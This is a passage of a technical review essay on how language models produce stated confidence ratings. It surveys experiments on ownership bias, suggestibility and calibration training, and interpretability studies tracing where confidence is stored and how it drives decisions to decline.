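A model produces a stated confidence such as "95%" the same way it produces an answer such as "1932", by predicting the next token from the text so far. It does not look up a number that it stored when it answered. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) makes the same point, that when a model is asked how confident it is, "the answer is more text". The paper adds that models have learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often those people are right, and concludes that calibration has to come from outside the model.

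### The argument and its regress

A sceptic could develop this observation into an argument that a stated confidence does not reveal any confidence the model already had:

1. The model generates its report from all the text before it, including the answer.
2. That text has features with no bearing on whether the answer is true.
3. If those features change the report, it is not a pure reading of a confidence that existed beforehand.
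4. Asking the model how reliable its report is produces another report, with the same problem.

A language model generates its confidence report from all the earlier text, including the answer it is rating, but that answer could have almost no effect on the report. Only an experiment can show how much each part of the text affects the report.

The text also has features that don't affect whether the answer is true, such as the choice between "1932" and "It opened in 1932". The answer's source is harder to classify because it can be evidence of whether the answer is true.

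The third step depends heavily on the word "pure", because an impure measure of confidence can still be useful. A report that moves by 2 points when someone rewords the answer is usable, but one that moves by 40 points is useless for most purposes. Also, if the new wording made the model itself more confident, an accurate report would rise too. A change in the report therefore shows that either the report or the confidence behind it depends on irrelevant text, but it doesn't show which.

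The last step starts a regress. If the user asks how reliable the 95% is, the model might reply "Quite reliable", and the user would then need to know how reliable that reply is. Further questions can't settle this, because every reply comes from the same process. A researcher can instead take 1,000 answers that the model rated at 95% and count how many were right, which doesn't rely on the model's assessment of its own reliability.

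### Human ratings are also new behaviour

People also produce something new when they rate their confidence. Seo and colleagues cite neuroscience research that describes confidence as the result of evidence people accumulate after a decision. On this view, someone who says "I'm 80% sure" arrived at that number after they answered.

Psychologists use confidence ratings even though each rating is itself a new response. A measuring instrument only has to vary with what it measures and be checkable by other means. New output can therefore be a measurement, but this doesn't establish whether a particular model's reports vary with its confidence.

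A confidence report could be accurate about either the chance that the answer is correct, which an answer key can check, or the model's own uncertainty, which requires a test of faithfulness. These can require different numbers. If a bridge opened in 1932 but the model outputs "1931" in 95 of 100 samples, a report of 95% confidence in "1931" would be faithful to the model's uncertainty, while a report of 5% would correctly indicate that the answer is probably wrong.

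Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because a researcher can repeat a conversation with only one feature changed and ask for the confidence rating again, and the model will have no memory of the first attempt.

### The turn that contains the answer

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used this kind of experiment to measure how much a rating depends on the answer's apparent author. For multiple-choice questions from MMLU, they presented each of the four options as the answer, once in the assistant's turn and once in the user's. They asked for the rating as P(True), as a percentage, or as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The table shows averages for six post-trained open models, with averages for their base versions in the last column.

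| Method | Extra confidence in the assistant's turn | ECE, assistant's turn | ECE, user's turn | ECE, base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 points | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Percentage | 18 points | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Phrase | 27 points | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The models differed widely. The larger Llama model, reporting confidence as percentages, rated answers in the assistant's turn only 1.5 points higher, while the larger Qwen model, using phrases, rated them 46 points higher. GPT-5.2, a closed model, had gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points across the three methods. On arithmetic problems, questions about misconceptions and MMLU questions without options, the open models' average gaps ranged from about 8 to 20 points.

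This is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models in effect treat having given an answer as a sign that they were confident in it. That inference would be reasonable in ordinary use. These models choose the right option on about 73% of the MMLU questions, so an answer in the assistant's turn usually deserves more confidence than an option picked at random. In this experiment, however, the researchers put all four options there, including the three wrong ones. Part of the bias may therefore come from an inference that is usually sound but fails under unusual conditions.

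Moving the answer to the user's turn is easy, and it lowered the ECE of all six models with all three methods. This improvement is less impressive because three quarters of the options were wrong, so anything that reduced all the ratings would have helped. A constant rating of 25% would have had an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.19. With the answer in the user's turn, the average Brier score was 0.21 for P(True), 0.35 for percentages and 0.18 for phrases, so only the phrases beat the constant rating, and narrowly. The ratings of the four options also remained incoherent, because on average they still added up to more than 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 198% and 315% with the answer in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% with it in the user's.

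The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because the two prompts also differed in wording. For percentages and phrases, the prompts used "your answer" when the answer was in the assistant's turn and "the answer" when it was in the user's.

A result from Kim and Kang seems to contradict the ownership bias. They took the answer a model had just given, inserted it into the text, and had the model write only the probability. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, average confidence changed by at most 0.022, and on average 97% of individual ratings stayed exactly the same.

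But Kim and Kang put the answer back where it had been, after "Guess:" in the assistant's turn. The model therefore received nearly the same text as before, and the same text produces the same probabilities. Their experiment changed who had written the answer, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues wrote the answer themselves both times and changed its position. Together, the two experiments suggest that the "own" answer in ownership bias is whatever text is in the assistant's turn, regardless of who wrote it.

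### Ratings that hardly respond to the answer

A rating can also be wrong because it doesn't depend on the answer. Seo and colleagues sampled up to 30 different answers to each trivia question from the model they were testing. For every answer, they recorded the probabilities the model gave to the ratings 0 to 9, and they compared these distributions in pairs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 0.69 if they don't overlap. For both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the values clustered near 0, although some pairs of answers got clearly different ratings. The pattern was the same for the options in two multiple-choice tests.

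In another test, researchers replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens. Llama and a Mistral model still reported high confidence, although there was no answer to rate.

Kim and Kang inserted answers from other sources after "Guess:" and found that the ratings depended at least partly on the answer. Answers that belonged to a different question averaged only 0.18, while plausible wrong answers averaged 0.76, though on a different and generally harder group of questions. The ratings separated right answers from plausible wrong ones much less well. On average, the reference answer was rated only 0.056 higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question. It had the higher rating in 32% of pairs, the same rating in 46% and a lower one in 22%, which gives an AUROC of 0.55 if ties count as half. The ratings apparently reflected whether an answer was the right kind of thing, but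 rarely which of two suitable names was correct.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 models. To measure sensitivity to an answer's meaning, they sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They compared the difference in confidence between the largest and smallest groups with the differences inside the largest group. A score of 0 means the answer's meaning makes no difference to the confidence. Stated confidence scored 0.03 on a set of science questions and 0.07 on PopQA, compared with 0.18 and 0.25 for P(True).

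The measure counts a change in either direction, so a score that moves at random can look sensitive. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, random scores reached 0.18, the same as P(True) on the science questions. But P(True) was much more consistent than random scores across answers with the same meaning.

The same simulation shows that a score can do well on ordinary tests by following only the difficulty of the questions and ignoring the answers. Xia and colleagues gave each imaginary question a difficulty between 0 and 1, and used the chance of getting the question right as the confidence in every answer to it. This score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

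Seo and colleagues developed ADVICE, a fine-tuning method that makes a model's confidence ratings depend on its answer. They selected trivia questions that a model got right and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. The training loss has one term that preserves the model's ability to answer and three others that push apart the confidence distributions for the right and wrong answers, put the right answer's average rating above the wrong one's, and make the two averages add up to 1. About 1,000 to 2,000 pairs were enough. The table gives results for trivia and for MMLU, which was not used in training.

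| Model and test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trivia | 0.219 | 0.062 | 0.527 | 0.774 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 0.210 | 0.056 | 0.501 | 0.659 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | 0.169 | 0.104 | 0.562 | 0.770 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.269 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.692 |
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.328 | 0.145 | 0.516 | 0.747 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.353 | 0.287 | 0.515 | 0.627 |

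After training, confidence fell sharply when the researchers masked the answer, so the ratings depended on the answer. For Gemma, adding only the term that pushes the distributions apart reduced the expected calibration error on trivia from 0.230 to 0.086. This supports the claim that ignoring the answer causes much of the overconfidence.

It is less clear which property of the answer the models learned to use. In the training pairs, the right answer was always the one the model gave by default, and the wrong one came from random sampling. A model could therefore do well in training by rating its usual answers high and its rarer ones low, without learning anything about truth. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the AUROC after training was still below 0.60 for all three models.

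### The same answer in other words

Kim and Kang also tested whether different forms of a correct answer get the same confidence rating. The trivia set lists several accepted forms for many answers, so they inserted the main reference form and then the first alternative. The models rated the main form 0.114 higher on average. The difference ranged from 0.030 for Llama to 0.225 for Qwen3.5-9B, and it came entirely from questions where the two forms differed.

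The models may simply have rated familiar wording higher. When a model had answered correctly in its own words, those words matched the main form of the answer 77% of the time and the alternative form 18% of the time. Wording mattered more than truth here, though a rater might reasonably doubt an odd spelling. On the trivia questions, the main form of the right answer scored 0.074 higher than a plausible wrong answer, but when Kim and Kang used the alternative form, the wrong answer scored 0.019 higher.

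The models' confidence was also 0.044 higher for their own wrong answers than for another model's wrong answers to the same questions, although the prompt didn't identify who had written them. This isn't necessarily a bias, because a model presumably gives an answer because it assigns that answer a higher probability than others, and a good confidence score should reflect this.

Xia and colleagues found that the wording of an answer had hardly any effect on stated confidence. Their stability score, which is 1 minus the typical spread of the ratings for answers with the same meaning, was 1.00 on the science questions and 0.98 on PopQA. Rewriting the instructions in ten ways also made almost no difference.

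Xia and colleagues' result probably differs from Kim and Kang's because the two studies compared different kinds of answers. Xia and colleagues used answers the model had sampled itself, so all the wordings were ones it tends to use, while Kim and Kang's alternatives were often wordings it seldom writes. The high stability also means little, because stated confidence hardly changed even when the answer's meaning did.

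### Accepting whatever the prompt suggests

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, suggest that a model's confidence in a claim can rise just because the claim appears in the prompt. They call this suggestibility and expected it to be strongest where a model knows least. In the slides for a conference talk, they illustrate it with a model that knows nothing about a person called Kang Ji-hwan. The model replies "90%" when asked about the claim that he was born in 1980, and "90%" again when asked separately about 1990. These ratings add up to 180%, even though the two claims can't both be true.

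To test the idea, they asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 trivia questions and collected ten candidate answers to each. They had the model judge each candidate separately and added up the values of P(True), correcting for candidates that overlapped in meaning. If P(True) reflected whether the model could answer a question, the totals would be near 0 on questions it got wrong and near 1 on those it got right. If the model also gave its wrong answers a high P(True), the totals would be similar for both groups. The mean and median totals were higher for the questions Qwen got wrong, as the hypothesis predicts. Some of those totals were near 0, however, so the model did not accept every candidate.

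Wang and Stengel-Eskin acknowledge that such ratings may not be strictly irrational. Suppose people who mention someone's birth year are right 60% of the time. Then 60% is a sensible rating for 1980 when somebody mentions 1980, and for 1990 when somebody else mentions 1990. Each rating rests on different evidence, so the two can add up to more than 100%. But this reasoning holds only if the mention is evidence, and in the experiment the candidates came from the model's own list of likely answers, most of which had to be wrong.

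The remedy is to have the model rate the answer and several rivals in separate prompts, then divide by the total:

corrected rating = stated rating / max(1, sum of the ratings of the answer and its rivals)

If a model gives 0.90 to "1932", 0.60 to "1931" and 0.30 to "1928", the total is 1.80, and the corrected ratings are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The formula divides by the total or by 1, whichever is larger, so it does not raise low ratings when none of the candidates seems likely. A separate language model reduces the weight of rivals that repeat one another or do not contradict the main answer.

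The full method, DINCO, averages the corrected rating with agreement between repeated answers. If agreement on the answer 1932 were 0.70, the final score would be 0.60. Wang and Stengel-Eskin combine the two because the answer Qwen was most likely to generate and the one it rated highest matched on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. DINCO's average ECE was 0.077 lower than the best competing method's on trivia, 0.092 lower on SimpleQA and 0.055 lower on claims in biographies. It did better with ten calls to the model than agreement alone did with 100.

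Wang and Stengel-Eskin's correction relies on the strong assumption that the model has a hidden confidence that obeys the rules of probability, and that suggestion multiplies the confidence in all the rival answers by about the same factor. The formula itself makes the ratings coherent, so the corrected numbers can't be evidence that the hidden confidence is coherent. The factor may also vary between answers. Suppose a model that knows the date well rates "1932" at 0.99, but also rates "1931" at 0.60 because it sounds plausible. The correction then cuts a well-founded 0.99 to 0.62. The good results suggest that such cases do not dominate, at least on these tests.

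### Training reports on a scoring rule

Developers can also train a model by penalising inaccurate reports. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, did this with three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The model writes an answer, then "Confidence:" and a number from 0 to 100. The loss uses the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each number i:

loss = Σᵢ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

This is the Brier score averaged over every number the model might have written, where y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of a right answer is 0.667, the expected loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on "67". Perfect training would therefore also remove the randomness from the report.

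Li and colleagues trained on one set of questions and tested on that set and four others. The average expected calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral. They think the method's performance suggests that the stated confidence is meaningfully aligned with the model's underlying uncertainty.

Better calibration does not show that a model is reporting its own uncertainty. ConfTuner's loss depends only on the confidence the model states and whether its answer was right, so a model could reduce the loss just by learning its error rate on each topic. An outside observer could learn the same error rates from the model's track record. Li and colleagues also used ConfTuner to calibrate answers from GPT-4o. The small model that rates those answers has no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so it can only predict whether they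 are right.

When a model repeats the same mistake, a prediction of whether its answer is correct should differ from a report of its own uncertainty. The scoring rule would push the model that keeps saying "1931" towards a report near 5%. That helps a user who wants the right date but misleads a researcher who wants to know how uncertain the model is. Researchers could test what a trained report follows by selecting questions where the model's answers agree with each other but are usually wrong, then checking whether the report matches the rate of agreement or the accuracy.

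Training can also improve discrimination without explicitly making ratings depend on the answer. Seo and colleagues trained Gemma and Mistral on the same questions with ADVICE and with ConfTuner, whose loss does not explicitly require different ratings for different answers. ConfTuner had the higher AUROC for both models on all three tests. On MMLU, for example, Gemma's AUROC was 0.757 with ConfTuner and 0.659 with ADVICE.

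A scoring rule can also fail because the model hardly ever states the right confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each training question from three open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and even wrong answers mostly came with high confidence. They then trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, using a reward for correct answers minus the squared error of the stated confidence. Afterwards, the model's accuracy was 39 points lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

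In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the outputs it tries. Wang and colleagues proved that the training pressure on each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose a model is right on 30% of certain problems but states 95% in 999 of 1,000 attempts and 30% in the other one. Their formula makes the training pressure towards 30% about 250 times weaker than if the model stated the two numbers equally often.

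Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each question and set the target confidence for each response to the average of the question's success rate and the response's own score, which is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 70% of the responses about the bridge are right, the target is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. The training examples cover all the target values equally, and the model learns reasoning only from responses with right answers. The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over eight mathematics tests and eight other tests.

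| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Wang and colleagues report that AUROC did not improve during reinforcement learning alone, but on the final tests it was well above the untrained model's. The scarcity of low ratings therefore limits the scoring rule but does not make it useless. CalibSFT alone improved calibration on the tests outside mathematics but made discrimination worse. The model had learned to report lower numbers, but its way of deciding when to lower them worked only for mathematics. A predictor that relied on signs of difficulty in mathematics problems would behave this way.

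Wang and colleagues proved that averaging the targets doesn't change the best rating for the question as a whole. But a rating that can take the answer into account should aim at 1 or 0, as Finlay and colleagues argued, and the averaged targets pull it back towards the success rate.

Training a model to report its confidence can also change its answers. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems to state, after each answer, how often it had solved that problem in ten attempts. They applied the loss only to this confidence rating. On new problems of the same kind, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.207 to 0.057, but the average response also grew from 227 to 289 tokens, and accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%. On the harder problems in MATH-500, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 56.6%.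 About 20% of the responses to the school problems included some kind of check, such as "let me double-check", up from under 1.5% before the training.

When Jang and colleagues trained the model on random confidence labels instead, most of the gain in accuracy on the school problems disappeared, so the content of the labels mattered. The same parameters produce the answer and the rating, so adjusting them for one can affect the other. Jang and colleagues also tried asking for confidence before the reasoning, and accuracy fell below the untrained model's.

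A lower ECE after such training may therefore come partly from changes in the model's answers. To isolate the effect on its confidence reports, a researcher could have the model rate the same stored answers before and after training.

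## What a confidence report reflects inside the model

To find out where a model's stated confidence comes from, researchers record its activations while it rates an answer, then edit them and see whether the rating changes. Experiments on prompts and replies can show that the stated confidence changes with irrelevant text or fails to change with the answer, but they can't show what produces it inside the model.

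### Computed on request or retrieved

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested two hypotheses about when a model works out its confidence. The just-in-time hypothesis is that the model does this only when asked for a rating, by going back to the question and the answer. The cached retrieval hypothesis is that the model forms an estimate as it produces the answer, stores it in the activations at a nearby token, and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

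The order of the text lets us test these hypotheses. Suppose a prompt consists of the bridge question, "Answer: 1932", a line break, a request to rate the answer, and "Confidence:", in that order. The activations at the line break depend only on the text up to that point, so the request can't affect them. If they already contain the model's confidence, the model formed it without being asked for a rating.

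Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, on trivia questions. Gemma rated its confidence in each answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each starting with a different token. Its ratings were fairly good, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

### Editing the activations

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations. To find a direction for confidence, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not just reflect whether an answer was right.

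Adding this direction at the line break raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was greatest in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, where the model produces the rating, but was most effective there in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. If Gemma computed its confidence only on request, steering at the line break should have failed, because there would have been no confidence there to alter.

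Steering alone doesn't show that the model normally uses the line break, because artificially changing the activations there might affect confidence even if ordinary activity doesn't. The researchers therefore tried patching, which restores original activations after damaging the input. They replaced the numbers representing the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring those at the next token recovered none. In a separate test with undamaged answers, replacing the activations at the line break with an average disrupted some of the ratings, so Gemma does use information stored there.

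That information might just be the answer itself, which the model could evaluate when asked. To check, the researchers copied the activations at the line break from one question into another. Ratings of high-confidence answers fell when the copied activations came from a low-confidence answer, and ratings of low-confidence answers rose in the opposite swap. Swaps between answers with similar confidence did not produce these shifts. A stored "1932" would not help the model rate an answer about who painted a picture, so something more general than the answer's content must have carried over. That could be confidence or something that usually goes with it, such as how familiar the answer is.

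### Tracing the route

A model uses information from earlier tokens through attention. Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between particular tokens and counted how many ratings changed. They used a short prompt that called for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked route | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the final token to the token after the line break (control) | about 10% | none |
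| From the final token to the question and answer | about 10% | none |
| From the final token to the line break | about 21% | 30 to 36 |
| From the line break to the answer | about 20% | 22 to 28 |

The information behind the rating seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and later from the line break to the final token. The final token apparently doesn't draw on the question and answer directly, since blocking that route had no more effect than the control.

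This is unlikely to be the only route, because most ratings stayed the same under every one of these blocks. Results from the longer prompt with ten phrases also suggest other routes. When the researchers stopped all later tokens from using the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When they let the line break use it but still blocked the rest, 40% changed. Some of the tokens in the instructions must therefore take information directly from the answer, and they could do part of the evaluation after the request. Kumaran and colleagues claim only that cached retrieval is the dominant mechanism, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

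It is also less certain that the model forms its confidence while writing an answer. In these experiments, the model read the answer in its prompt, after a sentence introducing a question and an answer it had given before. Reading an answer produces the same activations as writing it only if all the earlier text is the same. An ordinary conversation doesn't include that sentence, which might itself lead the model to evaluate the answer.

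The main pattern held for ratings from 0 to 100, for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and for a smaller Qwen model. It partly held for Magistral Small, a reasoning model, where copying activations at the line break still changed the ratings but replacing them with an average had no effect. Information about the rating built up through the reasoning and was about as strong in the last reasoning token as at the line break, so the model could probably retrieve it from several places.

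### More than token probability

The stored signal seems to contain more than a record of how probable the answer's tokens were. Kumaran and colleagues summarised those probabilities in six ways, including their average, their lowest value and the value for the first token. Together the six summaries explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

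The model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token at the token just before the answer. In another test, steering, patching and averaging activations there all left the confidence rating unchanged. Neuroscientists distinguish between confidence read directly from the evidence behind a decision and confidence that comes from separately evaluating the decision. Kumaran and colleagues favour the second explanation for Gemma, and think the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

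Their results show that the rating isn't just a copy of the token probabilities. But the 38% is a share of the variation in ratings, not in accuracy. The average token probability had an AUROC of 0.75 for telling right answers from wrong ones, and the ratings had 0.71, so whatever else went into the ratings did not make them better at this than token probability alone. The 38% also comes from layer 40, well after the layers where steering at the line break worked best, so Gemma may not use all of that information when it writes the rating.

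### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

If the rating has its own source, that source may differ from the model's internal information about its accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for both in three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model questions without mentioning confidence, and trained a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict how often the model would be right in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. They trained a second probe to predict the number the model stated, using prompts that asked how confident it was that it could answer correctly.

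Each probe defines a direction in the model's activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite. The similarity between these two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that a model contains good information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the result means the probes' directions have almost nothing in common. Comparing single directions could miss a wider overlap, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with about 79 degrees for random sets.

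However, the activations came from two different prompts, and a model might represent the same estimate differently after "solve this problem" than after "rate your confidence, but do not solve it". The model also had no answer to rate under either prompt, so the finding is about predicting success on a question. It may not apply when a model rates an answer it has already given, such as "1932".

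When Miao and Ungar compared average activations instead of probes, using only the confidence prompt, the two directions were partly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. With a prompt that asked for both a confidence rating and a solution, the similarity became negative, reaching −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with rating confidence. But this prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so the change must have come from the instructions rather than from any written reasoning.

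The researchers also used steering to correct the stated numbers. For each mathematics problem, they steered the model until its stated confidence was close to the accuracy probe's estimate. The ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. This shows that steering can easily control a stated number. The improvement in calibration came from the probe, which the researchers had trained on graded answers, and steering made the model repeat the probe's estimate. The result does not show whether an outside observer could make the same estimate from the question alone.

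### A circuit that raises confidence in wrong answers

A circuit is a small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for a circuit that produces overconfidence in two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. They collected questions the models had answered wrongly, replaced each wrong answer with the correct one, and asked the model for its confidence again. They selected the cases where the replacement made the model much less confident and traced which connections in the network accounted for the difference.

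Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each model eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings over low ones. Most of the effect came from a few components in the middle and later layers. For Qwen, eight of the ten most important components on one set of questions were also in the top ten on the other two sets.

In the selected cases, the correct answer got the lower rating, so the circuit must respond to something other than truth. It might respond, for example, to how typical an answer is of the model's output. Kim and Kang's finding that models rate their own wrong answers above another model's fits this explanation.

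Zhao and colleagues then weakened the circuit during the rating by subtracting the average difference between the activations for wrong and correct answers. On PopQA, at the best subtraction strengths, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.020. The drop could mean that the models had become better at recognising their errors, or only that all their ratings were lower, which would improve the ECE of any very overconfident model.

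The researchers evaluated the change with ECE, Brier scores and reliability diagrams, none of which measures discrimination on its own. But the Brier scores allow a rough check of it. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average excess confidence, g. Subtracting g from every rating lowers the Brier score by g² and leaves the AUROC unchanged. The middle column of the table shows the effect this subtraction would have.

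| Model | Brier score before | After lowering every rating equally (calculated) | Best score with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.430 | 0.188 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.495 | 0.170 | 0.146 |

Lowering every confidence rating by the same amount would account for about 81% of Qwen's improvement and 93% of Llama's. The rest could come from better discrimination or from changes in the distances between ratings that leave their order the same, so there is no clear evidence that steering helped either model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

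Stronger interventions may even have made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers replaced the circuit's activations with an average, Llama had its lowest ECE, 0.018, but its Brier score was 0.161. Moderate steering gave a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146. A worse Brier score despite better calibration suggests that the ratings differed less between right and wrong answers. For comparison, a model that was right 20% of the time and rated every answer 0.20 would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16.

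The experiment shows that a few components push these models' confidence ratings up. This result is compatible with cached retrieval, since a model could retrieve a stored signal and then inflate it while writing the rating.

### Confidence and the decision to decline

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked whether a model's internal confidence affects what it does as well as what it reports. They gave four models multiple-choice questions with four options, and later repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining to answer.

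GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions in the second round. The calibrated probability of its first-round answer predicted which ones it would decline much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when that probability was about 0.77. To test whether this relationship was more than a correlation, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B while it chose. Strong steering towards low confidence made it decline 66.5% of the questions, while strong steering towards high confidence made it decline only 7.0%. The accuracy of the answers it gave fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, as expected if it was answering questions it would otherwise have declined.

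Altering these activations clearly changes the decision, but they may represent an inclination to answer rather than confidence in the answer. To build the steering direction, the researchers compared cases where the best answer was much more probable than declining with cases where the two were closer. The direction therefore includes the tendency to decline, so adding or subtracting it would change that tendency even if the model's confidence stayed the same.

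The same problem affects their analysis of how steering worked. They attribute 67% of the effect to confidence shifting from the option to decline to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But their measure of the confidence shift includes the probability of declining, which is almost the outcome they wanted to explain.

In all four models, confidence stated in words also helped predict whether the model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for token probability. But it was worse than token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

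### Commitment and correctness

If a model's stated confidence predicts its behavior better than it predicts whether its answers are right, that confidence may not be mainly an estimate of correctness. Kumaran (2026) tested this in a follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Four models answered factual questions from SimpleQA and harder science questions from MMLU-Pro, all in multiple-choice form and without reasoning.

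Each model first chose an answer. In a separate prompt, it rated how likely the answer was to be correct, either with the ten phrases or with a number from 0 to 100. In a later prompt, it saw the question and its answer and decided whether to commit to the answer, so that a user would see it, or decline. The earlier prompts did not mention this decision.

Kumaran calculated two AUROC values for each score. The first is the usual AUROC for correctness, and the second is the chance that an answer the model commits to has a higher score than one it declines to give. The "decision–truth gap" is the second minus the first. On SimpleQA, for example, Gemma 4's phrases had an AUROC of about 0.80 for the decision but only 0.53 for correctness.

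| Model and test | Gap for phrases | Gap for numbers | Gap for calibrated token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | 0.26 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3, SimpleQA | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
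| Qwen3, MMLU-Pro | 0.05 | 0.14 | −0.05 |

The phrases predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness in all eight cases, although the smallest gap could be due to chance. The numbers did so in six. One of the exceptions, Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, is weak evidence because over 98% of its numbers were 100. Token probability had a gap above 0.05 only for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

The prompt for the decision warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without this warning, GPT-4o declined 35% of the SimpleQA questions instead of 72%, but the phrases still had a larger gap than token probability in every case. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern on four tests. The gap for their phrases was positive in 15 of 16 cases, with a median of 0.16. Token probability is a weaker comparison for these models because a reasoning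 model has often chosen an answer before anyone can measure the probability.

### The threshold objection

A simpler explanation for these gaps is that the model estimates how likely each answer is to be correct and commits only when the estimate is high enough. In the earlier example of ten answers, four of the five rated 0.9 were right and two of the five rated 0.6 were right, so the ratings have an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness. Suppose the model commits to every answer rated 0.9 and withholds every answer rated 0.6. The ratings then predict the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, and the gap is 0.29, larger than any in the table. Changing the ratings to 0.8 and 0.4 would make them perfectly calibrated estimates of correctness without changing the gap.

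A model could produce a gap just by applying a threshold to an honest estimate of correctness. Kumaran raises this objection and answers it with a residual analysis. For each model and test, Kumaran fitted a line that predicted stated confidence from token probability, then subtracted the prediction from the stated confidence. The residual is how much higher or lower the stated confidence was than the line predicted.

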